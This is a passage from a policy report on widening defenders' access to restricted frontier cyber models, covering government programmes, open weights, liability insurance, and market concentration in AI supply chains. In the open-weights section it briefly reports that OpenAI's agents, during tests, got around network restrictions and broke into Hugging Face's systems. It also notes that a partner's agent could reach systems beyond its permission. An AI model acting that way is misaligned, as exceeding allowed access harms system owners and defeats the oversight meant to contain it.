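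Companies also have to be willing to share what they find. Shane Barney, a former security chief at the US immigration service, told GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that this could be one of Gold Eagle's biggest challenges. A 2015 law protects companies from some legal claims when they share information about cyber threats. In early September, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, warned that the law was due to expire at the end of the month. It suggested that contracts with Gold Eagle might offer some protection instead. Mayer Brown (2026) also asked in July what software makers and infrastructure owners would have to promise about writing and installing patches.

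A store of unpatched flaws is also an obvious target, which Moussouris called a "bug jackpot". FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (2026) reports that the Treasury's financial crimes unit took some systems offline in late November after an intruder got in. VINCE runs at Carnegie Mellon, so the breach is not evidence that Gold Eagle's data is unsafe, but it could still make a company hesitate to send its worst unpatched flaws to a Treasury-led programme.

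At the launch, the White House (2026) said that Gold Eagle had begun to receive and rank flaws, but it gave no numbers. No public count of the reports it has handled or the patches that followed seems to have appeared since. Moussouris had urged the government to record a baseline early, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the programme had helped. Anthropic publishes a count of the flaws it has found in open-source software, so outsiders can at least see how many remain unpatched.

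### Help for community banks, rural hospitals and utilities

The executive order also directs the government to help the organisations least likely to get a model on their own. Section 2(c)(iii) requires CISA to issue directives or guidance that make it easier for state and local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure to get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". The order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. It doesn't guarantee anyone a model, and everything in it depends on available funds.

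A CISA directive encourages civilian federal agencies to repair the riskiest flaws first, but such directives generally don't bind private organisations. The most visible help for hospitals has come from other parts of the government. On 26 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the health department launched Project Lifeline 250, a pilot that offers rural hospitals free cybersecurity help (Geller, 2026, *US launches program to deliver free cybersecurity help to rural hospitals*). It covers hospitals in South Carolina and follows an earlier project for water systems in Texas (DiMolfetta, 2026, *White House takes Texas water cybersecurity model to rural hospitals*). Both projects connect infrastructure operators with industry support.

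Hands-on help may well be more useful to a rural hospital than a login to Mythos, but nearly four months after the order's 30-day deadline, it is a pilot in one state. There seems to be no public record of any community bank, rural hospital or local utility getting access to a covered frontier model because of section 2(c)(iii).

CISA may also lack the people to do much more. It is rebuilding after staffing cuts and has scheduled a year-long review of its services (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*). The White House also left it out of a new AI task force. Experts said the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*).

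States can fill some of the gap. In August California announced an AI Cyber Defense Program to detect flaws, strengthen networks and respond to attacks across state systems and critical infrastructure. A small utility in a state without such a programme has to rely on its suppliers or an intermediary like the Center for Internet Security, or apply to a developer itself.

### Open-weight models

With an open-weight model, nobody applies and nobody decides. A defender can also search confidential code without sending it to another company.

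Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance in July without OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, as Cawley (2026) reports in *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance*. The alliance says it aims to use AI tools to find flaws, judge whether attackers could exploit them, help programmers write safer code and manage patches. The tools are meant for AI agents as well as ordinary software.

Cawley asks whether the alliance was a response to an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. During internal tests between May and July, OpenAI's agents got around network restrictions and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Whatever prompted the launch, Nvidia has commercial reasons to support open models, since organisations that run their own models need chips. Nvidia is also a Glasswing launch partner, so it benefits from restricted access while promoting an alternative to it.

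The main objection to open weights is that users can remove the safeguards. A developer can train a model to refuse to write exploits, but someone with the weights can retrain it on examples in which it complies.

The effect of releasing a model openly depends on what attackers can already download. If an equally capable Chinese model is freely available, another open release gives attackers little and may give cautious defenders a model they are allowed to use. If the new model is well ahead of every other open one, releasing it immediately ends the defenders' head start. So even if a developer was right to publish one model, publishing its successor a year later could be a mistake.

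Open weights also help the smallest organisations less than supporters might hope. A rural hospital with no security staff still needs someone to install the model, pay for the hardware and fix the vulnerabilities it finds. Security companies and scanning bodies that serve such hospitals would gain more.

### The options compared

The ratings below are judgements because few of these arrangements have published results. Insurers might also help widen access safely through the conditions and prices they set for cover.

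| Mechanism | Reach | Speed | Leak risk | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria, reasons and appeals | Eligible applicants whom the developer wrongly refused | Days to weeks per case | Low if fraud checks stay private | Developer |
| Independent allocator | All eligible applicants | Slow to set up | Similar to selection by the developer | A levy on developers, or government |
| Reserved places through an intermediary | Small and public bodies that the intermediary serves | Months | Moderate, since many may share an account | Developer, intermediary or government |
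| Fixed end date | Partners' rivals and other vetted defenders | Known in advance, for example 90 days | Rises with the number of users | Mainly the developer, through extra vetting |
| Credits and paid repairs | Everyone who uses the repaired open-source code and updates it | About two weeks for a severe bug, longer with a backlog | Low | Developers, foundations and large users of the code |
| Scanning for others | Organisations that can't get or run the model | Quick to scan, slower to repair | A leak exposes the scanned products, not the model | Developer, government or code owner |
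| Gold Eagle | Potentially most US infrastructure, but results are unpublished | Possibly weeks or months without more analysts | High, because it gathers many unpatched flaws | Mainly the federal government |
| Open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware and skills | Immediate | Complete and irreversible | Developer for training, users for hardware |

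## Insurance and liability as a route to wider access

Insurance could help small organisations get into access programmes, because an insurer would cover compensation for harm that the organisation could not afford to pay. No programme is publicly known to require insurance or to accept it in place of other checks, but most contracts between developers and their partners are private and may include such terms.

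Suppose criminals steal a partner's account and use the model to do $50 million of damage to hospitals. If the partner is Microsoft, the hospitals can sue a company that is able to pay, but if it is a ten-person security firm with $1 million in assets, they can recover at most $1 million. Lawyers call such a firm "judgment-proof" because it can't pay what a court orders. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) also treats this as a safety problem, since a firm that can't lose more than it owns has too little reason to be careful.

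The hospitals might then sue the developer, which chose the firm and has far more money. That risk gives the developer a financial reason to prefer large partners, in addition to their reach and better security.

It is uncertain how a court would divide the cost. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to a customer to the previous twelve months' fees, and that Anthropic's terms are comparable. If a model crashes a partner's own network, the partner may therefore bear most of the cost. The limit wouldn't bind the hospitals, because they never signed that contract, but they might have to prove that the developer or the partner had been careless.

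Lawmakers could remove the burden of proving carelessness for some harms. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends this rule, called strict liability, for a subset of AI harms, and compulsory insurance for some uses. If only the developer were strictly liable for its partners' misuse, it would have even more reason to avoid small partners. Making only the partner liable would still leave the victims of a ten-person firm mostly unpaid.

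### Insurance as a condition of access

Proof of insurance already decides who can enter most large oil ports. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian crude. The ships could no longer unload, and Iran's oil exports fell sharply, according to CSIS. An access programme could use insurance in a similar way:

1. The developer decides how much cover a partner needs, say $50 million for harm to other people.
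2. The applicant goes to an insurer, which inspects its login security, its staff checks and its plans for the model.
3. The insurer refuses, or offers a price with conditions, such as a limit of five users.
4. The developer confirms the policy, runs its own fraud and ownership checks, and opens the account.
5. The insurer inspects the firm again during the year. If the firm breaks the conditions and loses its cover, the developer suspends the account.
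6. If someone misuses the account and the victims win a claim, the insurer pays up to the limit.

The insurer would have better incentives than most other gatekeepers, because it loses premiums if it turns away a safe applicant and pays claims if it accepts a dangerous one. An auditor usually earns the same fee either way. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) makes this case for AI insurance in general. Its lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells such insurance.

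AIUC already ties cover to a standard called AIUC-1, which requires a company to get its AI agents certified and have outside testers evaluate them every quarter. The voice-software company ElevenLabs became a named policyholder in February 2026. But AIUC-1 assesses whether an AI agent is safe and reliable. The people running an access programme need to know whether a firm's staff are honest and whether a thief could get into its account, so the standard would need quite different tests.

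### What the cover would cost

In a hypothetical example, a ten-person firm has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $50 million loss through its access. The expected loss is 0.1% of $50 million, or $50,000 a year. An insurer also has to pay its staff, keep money in reserve and make a profit. If it adds 60% to cover these, known as the loading, the annual premium is $80,000.

That is 4% of yearly revenue for a firm that takes in $2 million. A hyperscaler with $200 billion in yearly revenue takes in the same amount in about 13 seconds.

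The insurance would also mostly protect other people. Without it, the firm can lose only its $1 million in assets, so the risk costs it about $1,000 a year, and victims bear the other $49,000. The firm will therefore pay $80,000 for the policy only if the developer requires it, and it may well decide not to apply at all.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Firm pays per year |
|---|---|---|
| Its own policy | $50,000 plus 60% | $80,000 |
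| A pool of 500 similar firms | $50,000 plus 20% | $60,000 |
| The same pool, with a 90% subsidy | 10% of $60,000 | $6,000 |
| Its own policy, with a $5 million limit | 0.1% of $5 million, plus 60% | $8,000 |
| Its own policy, receiving scan results but no direct use of the model | 0.01% of $50 million, plus 60% | $8,000 |

Pooling helps because 500 firms are unlikely to have many losses in the same year. On average the pool would have one every two years. If the losses are independent, $100 million in reserve would be enough in more than 98% of years. That is $200,000 per firm, whereas a firm on its own would need $50 million. With less money held in reserve, the pool could charge a smaller loading. But it couldn't charge less than $50,000 per firm a year for long, because pooling doesn't prevent any losses.

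To get much below that, somebody else has to pay or the firm has to become less dangerous. The 90% subsidy would cost a developer $27 million a year for all 500 firms. OpenAI committed $1 billion in September to subsidised security tools, training and technical support (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI Commits $1 Billion to Cyberdefense Effort Amid Safety Scrutiny*, 2026), so a large developer could probably afford a subsidy of this size. The developer could also buy one group policy for all its small partners, so that they wouldn't each have to negotiate with an insurer.

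The $5 million limit is cheap only because it leaves victims with up to $45 million in unpaid losses. If giving the firm scan results really cuts the chance of misuse to a tenth, it costs the same as the limit and also reduces the harm.

### A shared pool with a government backstop

Even $50 million is small compared with the damage the worst cyberattacks cause. After the 2017 NotPetya attack, the drug maker Merck alone fought its insurers over about $1.4 billion in losses.

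The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s, when private insurers would not cover reactors at a price the utilities could pay. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 split the cost of an accident into layers. Each operator has its own private insurance. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all the operators contribute to the rest, backed by the federal government. They pay this second layer only after an accident, so they don't have to keep the whole sum in a fund. Because they share the cost of large accidents, they also have a reason to care about one another's safety.

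Trout and colleagues propose something similar for AI. CSIS puts the private layer in their sketch at roughly $500 million and the industry pool above it in the low tens of billions. Applied to an access programme, with an invented loss of $12 billion and a pool that stops at $10 billion, it could work like this:

- The partner's insurer pays the first $50 million.
- The developer's insurer pays the next $450 million.
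- The industry pool pays $9.5 billion.
- The government pays the remaining $2 billion.

A ten-person firm couldn't pay a share of that $9.5 billion, so the pool would have to consist of developers and perhaps their largest partners. Trout favours a mutual (an insurer owned by its policyholders) that covers a few major AI developers for catastrophes. He doesn't expect one to form without a law requiring the cover. The law would also stop developers from relying only on captives, subsidiaries that insure their own parent company and so bring in no outside scrutiny.

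Terrorism insurance is a second precedent. Insurers withdrew from that market after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which stalled big construction projects. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, the US government shares the cost of attacks that the Treasury secretary certifies as terrorism. AI Frontiers has published a proposal to adapt the programme to AI. The existing programme covers a cyberattack only if it is certified as terrorism, so it probably wouldn't help the victims of an ordinary criminal gang that used a stolen Mythos account.

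CSIS prefers the nuclear model. It reports that Trout and colleagues see the terrorism programme as a subsidy in practice and cite evidence that it has made policyholders less careful. It also warns that the nuclear scheme is hard to copy for AI, because the country has only about a hundred commercial reactors, in known places and under one regulator, while AI models run inside millions of business processes.

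The liability system for nuclear power fits restricted-access AI better than it fits AI in general, because the developer has a list of everyone with an account, much as the nuclear regulator has a list of reactors. It fits less well once an attack begins, since the victims could be anywhere and may be unable to show which AI model the attacker used.

### Scanning by cyber insurers

A small organisation could also benefit from a restricted model through its existing cyber insurance. The insurer would apply for access and, with the organisation's consent, act as the scanning body, checking the organisation's public systems and any code the organisation owns. The insurer would scan again before the policy came up for renewal. Under Anthropic's current rules, the insurer would need the separate approval that security firms need to work for clients.

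Coalition, a cyber insurer, already scans all its policyholders for exposed and badly configured systems at no extra cost. No insurer seems to have announced using a restricted model for such scans.

Insurers may have a financial reason to pay for better scans. Slides circulated by NAIC (2024), the association of American state insurance regulators, cite Coalition's finding that customers with one unresolved critical flaw were 33% more likely to make a claim. If repairing the flaw removed that whole difference, the chance of a claim would fall by a quarter. In a hypothetical case where a customer with such a flaw has a 2% yearly chance of a $200,000 claim, the insurer's expected cost is $4,000 a year. The repair would save the insurer about $1,000 of that, so a scan that led to the repair would be worth buying if it cost less. The real saving is probably smaller, since firms that ignore critical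 flaws tend to be careless in other ways.

Insurers may use the scans mainly to avoid risky customers. Tom Draper of Coalition told S&P Global that if attackers use advanced scanning, insurers should do the same as part of their "risk selection". A rural hospital with forty open flaws might be charged more or refused cover when it needed help. It might also worry that the insurer would later reject a claim because the hospital knew about a flaw and hadn't fixed it. A contract could address both problems by giving the hospital, say, 60 days to fix the flaws before the findings affect its cover.

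This seems the most practical of the insurance options. The insurer already has a reason to prevent claims, and because the hospital never gets an account, nobody has to price the risk that it will misuse the model. This option doesn't help organisations without cyber insurance, or volunteers whose code runs on other people's machines.

### What insurers were selling in 2025 and 2026

Insurers were mostly retreating from covering AI risk. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurance groups filed to exclude it from ordinary business policies, and that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April 2026. One of the broadest exclusions, from W.R. Berkley, applies to any "actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover because of an accusation alone.

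An insurer may file for an AI exclusion without using it. AIG, for example, got permission for one but said it had no plans to apply it. *RAND Read The Filings* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the research organisation RAND found that most insurers neither include nor exclude AI in their policies. A partner with an ordinary policy may therefore be covered for misuse of a model, but it might have to go to court to find out. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence to help insurers price AI, says that insurers are removing AI from policies faster than they are adding it (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*).

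A few companies sell AI cover. Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer and AIUC up to $50 million. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, paying when a system's accuracy falls below an agreed level. AXA XL covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models but not those that use someone else's, so most members of an access programme would not qualify. Developers are also short of cover. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks in 2025, less than the layer of private insurance that Trout and colleagues have in mind.

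Three weeks after the launch of Mythos Preview, Garlick (2026) reported in *Cyber insurers reassess AI exposure as Mythos shifts focus to policy coverage* that insurers were looking at the wording of their policies more than at their prices. Ordinary cyber policies generally cover an attack whatever tools the attacker used. The broker Willis Towers Watson saw no immediate change in prices or policies because of Mythos, according to Airmic, an association of risk managers. Coalition's *After Mythos* calls the model a real turning point but not the end of cyber insurance, though Coalition sells cyber insurance and has a commercial interest in that view.

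*Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold* (Sellers, 2026) reports that by October JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, was saying that AI had increased cyber risk tenfold, yet cyber insurance prices were still falling. Insurers may be right to stay calm, since VulnCheck found no surge in attacks in the first half of the year. They may also be cutting prices to win customers. If so, a cheap policy would be weak evidence that its holder is safe, and a developer shouldn't rely on it.

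### Can insurers judge this risk?

The hypothetical premium assumes a 0.1% chance of misuse, but nobody knows the real figure. At 1%, the same policy would cost $800,000. Claims records are little help in estimating the chance of misuse. Businesses rank AI as their second-biggest risk, but it isn't among the top 20 causes of claims at the insurer Allianz, which thinks many AI losses are recorded under other names (Hinton, 2026, *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*).

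Trout and colleagues would rely less on past claims and more on tests of each AI system, much as cyber insurers can hire people to attack a customer's network. Restricted release makes such testing harder because, as Pocock points out in a piece for the insurance broker Gallagher, it keeps the strongest models away from the people insurers rely on to evaluate them. A developer could help by giving those evaluators access and telling insurers how many accounts it has suspended and why. The suspension data would be especially useful, because the premium depends more on how often partners lose control of their accounts than on exactly what the model can do.

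Simultaneous losses are a bigger threat to the pool. Its $100 million reserve works only if the 500 firms have separate accidents. If a flaw in the developer's login system exposed all of them and each caused a $50 million loss, the total would be $25 billion. Cyber insurers have a related worry that attackers could use one flaw in popular software against thousands of their ordinary customers at once (Snape, in *How Anthropic’s Mythos is fueling cyber risk aggregation fears*). A government backstop would pay for such a disaster but wouldn't make it less likely.

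Insurance can also make people careless, which economists call moral hazard. Insurers usually respond by making the customer pay the first part of any loss, inspecting the customer, or refusing claims after gross negligence. But a ten-person firm can't pay much of a $50 million loss. If the insurer refuses to pay because an employee shared a password, the hospitals get almost nothing, which defeats the policy's main purpose. The law could make the insurer pay the victims first and then pursue the firm, but the insurer would recover at most the firm's $1 million and would raise its prices to match. The developer might also choose partners less carefully if it knew that somebody else's insurer would pay for a bad choice.

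Then someone has to show that the partner's access caused the damage. Exploit code doesn't reveal which model wrote it, and attackers could have used an open-weight model or written the code themselves. Anthropic normally stores Mythos prompts for 30 days, but a hospital may not discover a break-in for months. An insurer could require the partner to keep its records for a year or two, although customers with confidential code would dislike that.

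AI agents that act on their own complicate claims further. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026) reports that insurers are working out whether such an agent counts as an attacker under their policies and who is liable for what it does. This matters for access programmes because a partner's own agent could access systems beyond those it had permission to test.

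### Do insurers make their customers safer?

The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz doubt that insurers often reduce risk below what it would be without insurance. They argue that most of what insurers do only limits the carelessness that insurance itself creates. According to Trout's summary of the critics' evidence, insurers have underpriced risks to win market share, failed to coordinate, and encouraged customers to tick boxes or hide information to avoid being sued.

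Cyber insurance is a good example for the critics. Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, set shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently. They also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably helped finance more attacks.

Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue are more hopeful. In an article published by the Cato Institute, they argue that insurers can do some of a regulator's work because they have better information and lose money when they get it wrong. History offers some support. American insurers helped found Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment, and their inspectors worked in factories from 1926 to 1945, when injury rates fell by half, though better machinery also contributed to that fall.

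CSIS argues that cyber insurance failed because insurers could not see inside their customers' systems, and it wants licensed outside bodies to verify AI systems. Fathom, which developed that idea, sponsored the research. In an access programme, the developer already has much of the missing information because it sees who logs in and what they ask the model to do. If it shared warning signs with insurers, they could notice a careless partner before a theft, not just at the yearly renewal. But the developer can act on those signs itself by suspending the partner, so the insurer mainly adds money for victims and a second opinion from a company that isn't trying to sell access to the model.

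The critics' strongest argument concerns criminal misuse. Trout and colleagues, who want much more AI insurance, concede that insurers will always struggle to control or price this risk, which is the one that led developers to restrict these models. I think this is a bigger problem for using insurance to vet applicants than the shortage of claims data, which should ease with time. An insurer can check that a firm uses secure logins, but it is no better than the developer at spotting a criminal with a clean record and a registered company.

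Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about whether AI can be insured would prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies pay some AI claims and a specialist market will develop, as one did for cyber risk. This is consistent with Abraham's doubts about safety, since insurers may learn to sell profitable cover for access to restricted models without making anyone more careful.

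### Would premiums favour large firms?

Insurance requirements would probably favor large companies if every applicant had to buy its own policy. An inspection costs money even for a tiny firm, and a large company can spread that cost over far more revenue. It can also negotiate a lower price or use a captive, an insurer it owns, as Microsoft, Meta and Google have done for some of their cyber and platform risks. If the developer accepted a strong balance sheet in place of a policy, the largest partners would pay no premium.

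Pricing by risk could instead favor smaller firms. A hyperscaler with 5,000 users has many more accounts that could be stolen than a firm with five, so an insurer that priced per account would charge it more. The scholar Anat Lior argues that insurance can help smaller companies compete, because they find it harder than large ones to spread their risks. A firm that the developer now rejects as too risky could at least show that an insurer was willing to cover it.

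Even the subsidised premium of $6,000 is too much for the two volunteers whose code runs on a billion devices. They earn nothing from repairing it, although the repairs may be worth millions to everyone else. A developer that wants them in its programme has to pay their whole premium, or scan the code for them, which removes the need for insurance.

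## How concentration in chips, cloud and models affects safety

The firms that can most easily get and insure early access also supply much of what AI runs on. When a few companies control the chips, data centres and models, governments have fewer firms to watch and fewer places to enforce rules. But one company's mistake, or one government's order, then affects far more people. The leading developers also still race each other, even though there are so few of them.

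### How to measure concentration

Competition authorities use the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share of a market. If four firms have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the index is:

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

US authorities call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800, so this one, at 3,000, is well above that threshold. A monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, about 3.3 here. If the two smallest firms merged, the index would rise to 3,400, because 30² is 400 more than 20² + 10².

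A high score on the index doesn't prove that a firm is abusing its position, since the firm may simply have the best product. The index also treats every firm as independent, even if one owns part of another or two rent servers from the same company, and those links can matter as much for safety as market shares do.

### From chip factory to model

NVIDIA designs most AI chips but doesn't own the factories that make them. Taiwan's TSMC makes the most advanced chips, using machines that only ASML of the Netherlands sells, and then packages them with fast memory from one of three suppliers. Cloud companies put the chips in data centres and rent them to developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which use them to train and run models.

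Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured concentration at each step and found that it is lowest for models and cloud computing, which get most of the public attention, and much higher for chips and the minerals used to make them. The table combines those results with newer figures for foundries (factories that make chips for other companies) and cloud services.

| Step | Largest share | Index | Period |
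|---|---|---|---|
| Machines for printing the most advanced chips | ASML, 100% | About 10,000 | 2025 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | 2025 |
| AI chips | NVIDIA, 86% | At least 7,400 | 2025 |
| Foundries | TSMC, 72.5% | At least 5,300 | Second quarter of 2026 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Largest of three suppliers, 57% | 4,174 | 2025 |
| Chip-design software | Top three firms, 74% | 2,030 | 2025 |
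| Cloud services | Amazon, 26% | About 1,350 | Third quarter of 2026 |
| Use of models | Largest provider, 19% | About 1,150 | July 2026 |

TSMC held a record 72.5% of the foundry market in Q2, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung was second with 5.9%, and China's SMIC was third with 5.4% and growing quickly, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). The ten largest foundries took in $53.5 billion that quarter.

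The cloud market is bigger and more evenly divided. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that customers spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter, 55% more than a year earlier. Amazon had 26% of the market, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. Over the year, Amazon's share fell three percentage points and Google's rose three. Anthropic appeared in the ranking for the first time, with 2%.

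Few companies could afford to catch up with Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Amazon. Microsoft's capital spending was $19 billion in the quarter to June 2024. For all of 2026, Microsoft planned to spend about $170 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion and Amazon about $220 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Electricity is another obstacle, since a new American power plant typically waits about five years for a grid connection.

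The figure for models is the least reliable in the table. It comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. Chinese open-weight models handled about 66% of its traffic in July, but that traffic excludes people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly, and it includes cheap models alongside the most capable ones. When the first Glasswing partners started using Mythos Preview, Anthropic was the only company known to have a model of that class, so the index for that class was 10,000. It would have fallen to 5,000 by the end of April if OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had taken half of the market.

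Concentration by country is also high. Akimitsu counted frontier models by the nationality of their developers and got a provisional concentration index of 5,539 for 2026, close to what two countries with equal shares would produce. The US government can restrict all American developers, however many there are.

A monopoly far up the supply chain can do more damage by withholding a product than by raising its price. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal that some chips need, and it banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024. If gallium made up 0.1% of a chip's cost, doubling the price of gallium would make the chip only 0.1% more expensive, but a factory that couldn't get any gallium couldn't make the chip.

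Other countries can reduce this dependence, though not quickly. China mines 69% of rare earths but processes 90% of them, so much of its power comes from refineries, which other countries could also build. American competition law can do little about the dependence because the refineries, ASML and TSMC are all outside the United States.

### Partners that invest in, supply or compete with Anthropic

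The best public account of the money between cloud companies and AI developers is the FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The staff used the agency's legal powers to get internal documents about three partnerships. By January 2025, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google had invested $8 billion and $2.55 billion in Anthropic. Google agreed to invest another $1 billion in Anthropic that month, according to a news report cited by the AI Now Institute.

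Much of this money went back to the investors. Anthropic committed to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud and at least $3 billion on Google's. FTC staff call this "circular spending", and it lowers the investor's risk. One cloud company noted internally that if its partner failed, it could resell the computing equipment or use it itself.

The contracts also gave the cloud companies information and influence. At least one got advance notice of its partner's important decisions. In at least one partnership, the developer couldn't release a new model on its own service before offering it on the cloud partner's. One cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's output. The published report doesn't disclose which company had which terms, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic was under any such obligation when it launched Glasswing. A release clause like the one described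 could give a cloud company a contractual right to a new model, regardless of the selection criteria.

More of these ties followed in 2025. In March, Cisco's investment arm joined an Anthropic funding round. In October, Google agreed to supply Anthropic with up to a million of its own AI chips, which Broadcom helps to design. In November, Microsoft announced an investment in Anthropic of up to $5 billion and NVIDIA announced one of up to $10 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. At least six of Glasswing's eleven launch partners had therefore invested in Anthropic or supplied its computing before the programme began.

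| Launch partner | Investment in Anthropic | What it supplies | How it competes with Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $8 billion by January 2025 | Cloud services and its own AI chips | Its own models |
| Google | $2.55 billion by January 2025, plus $1 billion agreed that month | Cloud services and its own AI chips | Gemini models |
| Microsoft | Up to $5 billion, announced in November 2025 | Cloud services | Its own models and a stake in OpenAI |
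| NVIDIA | Up to $10 billion, announced in November 2025 | AI chips | Open-weight models |
| Broadcom | None known | Help in designing Google's AI chips | Little direct competition |
| Cisco | Took part in a 2025 funding round | Network equipment for data centres | Security products |
| CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks | None known | Security products | Security products, against Claude Security |

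The stakes may be larger now, and Anthropic has also had public shareholders since it listed on the stock market in November 2026. Its spending commitments have grown. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August. By November it had disclosed about $895 billion in future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

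OpenAI has also widened its partnerships. A reorganisation in October 2025 left Microsoft with about 27% of the company, but OpenAI no longer depends on Microsoft alone for computing. The following month, OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon. NVIDIA has invested in both developers. The AI Now Institute describes this change as a move from exclusive partnerships to mutual dependence.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft run so much of the world's software that almost any sensible list of partners would include them, so Anthropic's ties to them don't show that it chose its partners for the wrong reasons. But a developer that owes its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars would find it hard to leave one of them off the list or suspend it for breaking the rules. Nobody outside Anthropic can check how it would handle such a case, which is a good reason for someone independent to decide.

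### How concentration could make AI safer

A government can inspect three developers more thoroughly than thirty with the same staff. Agreements are also easier to reach and check in a small group. If every developer inspects every other, three developers need arrangements between three pairs, while ten need them between 45. Even bitter rivals have agreed to mutual inspections. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union opened their missile bases to each other's inspectors.

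Large developers can also afford better protection. If guarding a model against theft costs $100 million a year, that is 1% of a $10 billion annual budget and 20% of a $500 million one. Size alone doesn't guarantee good security, and as noted earlier, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute doubts that any AI company could keep out a hostile state. A large company may also store its models with several cloud providers, which gives thieves more places to steal them from.

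Governments can use the supply chain to enforce rules even on developers that don't cooperate. Computing power suits regulation because AI chips are easy to count, hard to hide in large numbers, and made by very few companies. Governments can also block shipments of chips, which they can't do with ideas or files. A rule about who may buy AI chips would be much harder to enforce if NVIDIA had dozens of equally good competitors spread across many countries.

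### Do fewer developers race less?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the main theoretical argument for having fewer developers. In its model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's skill is drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

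The teams also dislike losing to one another. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it has just made a disaster more likely by *ε*. The team stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

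*s* × *e* / *μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1

With more teams, each has less to lose from taking risks because it will probably not win anyway. With *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 1/2 when there are two teams and 1/5 when there are five, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%.

The results change if teams know how skilled they are. With an enmity of 0.5, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

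| What teams know | Skill matters little (*μ* = 1), two teams | Skill matters little, five teams | Skill matters a lot (*μ* = 5), two teams | Skill matters a lot, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own skill | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More competing teams usually make AI development less safe. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill. Then only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win in a field of five than in a smaller one. When every team's skill is public, the leader cuts corners if the runner-up is close behind, which is more likely in a larger field.

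Armstrong and colleagues conclude that merging teams usually helps and that knowing more about rivals can be dangerous. *Information in Risky Technology Races* disputes the second point and argues that public knowledge of capabilities seems to help, at least in the early, uncertain stages of a race. It also cautions against relying heavily on any one model, including its own.

Several assumptions in the 2013 model matter a great deal for real mergers. It assumes that teams are equally hostile to one another, that only the winner can cause a disaster, and that a merged team is no more skilled than a single one. It also assumes that no regulator can require a minimum level of safety and that a successful AI harms nobody outside the race. The last assumption excludes the danger that the winner uses a perfectly reliable AI to dominate everyone else.

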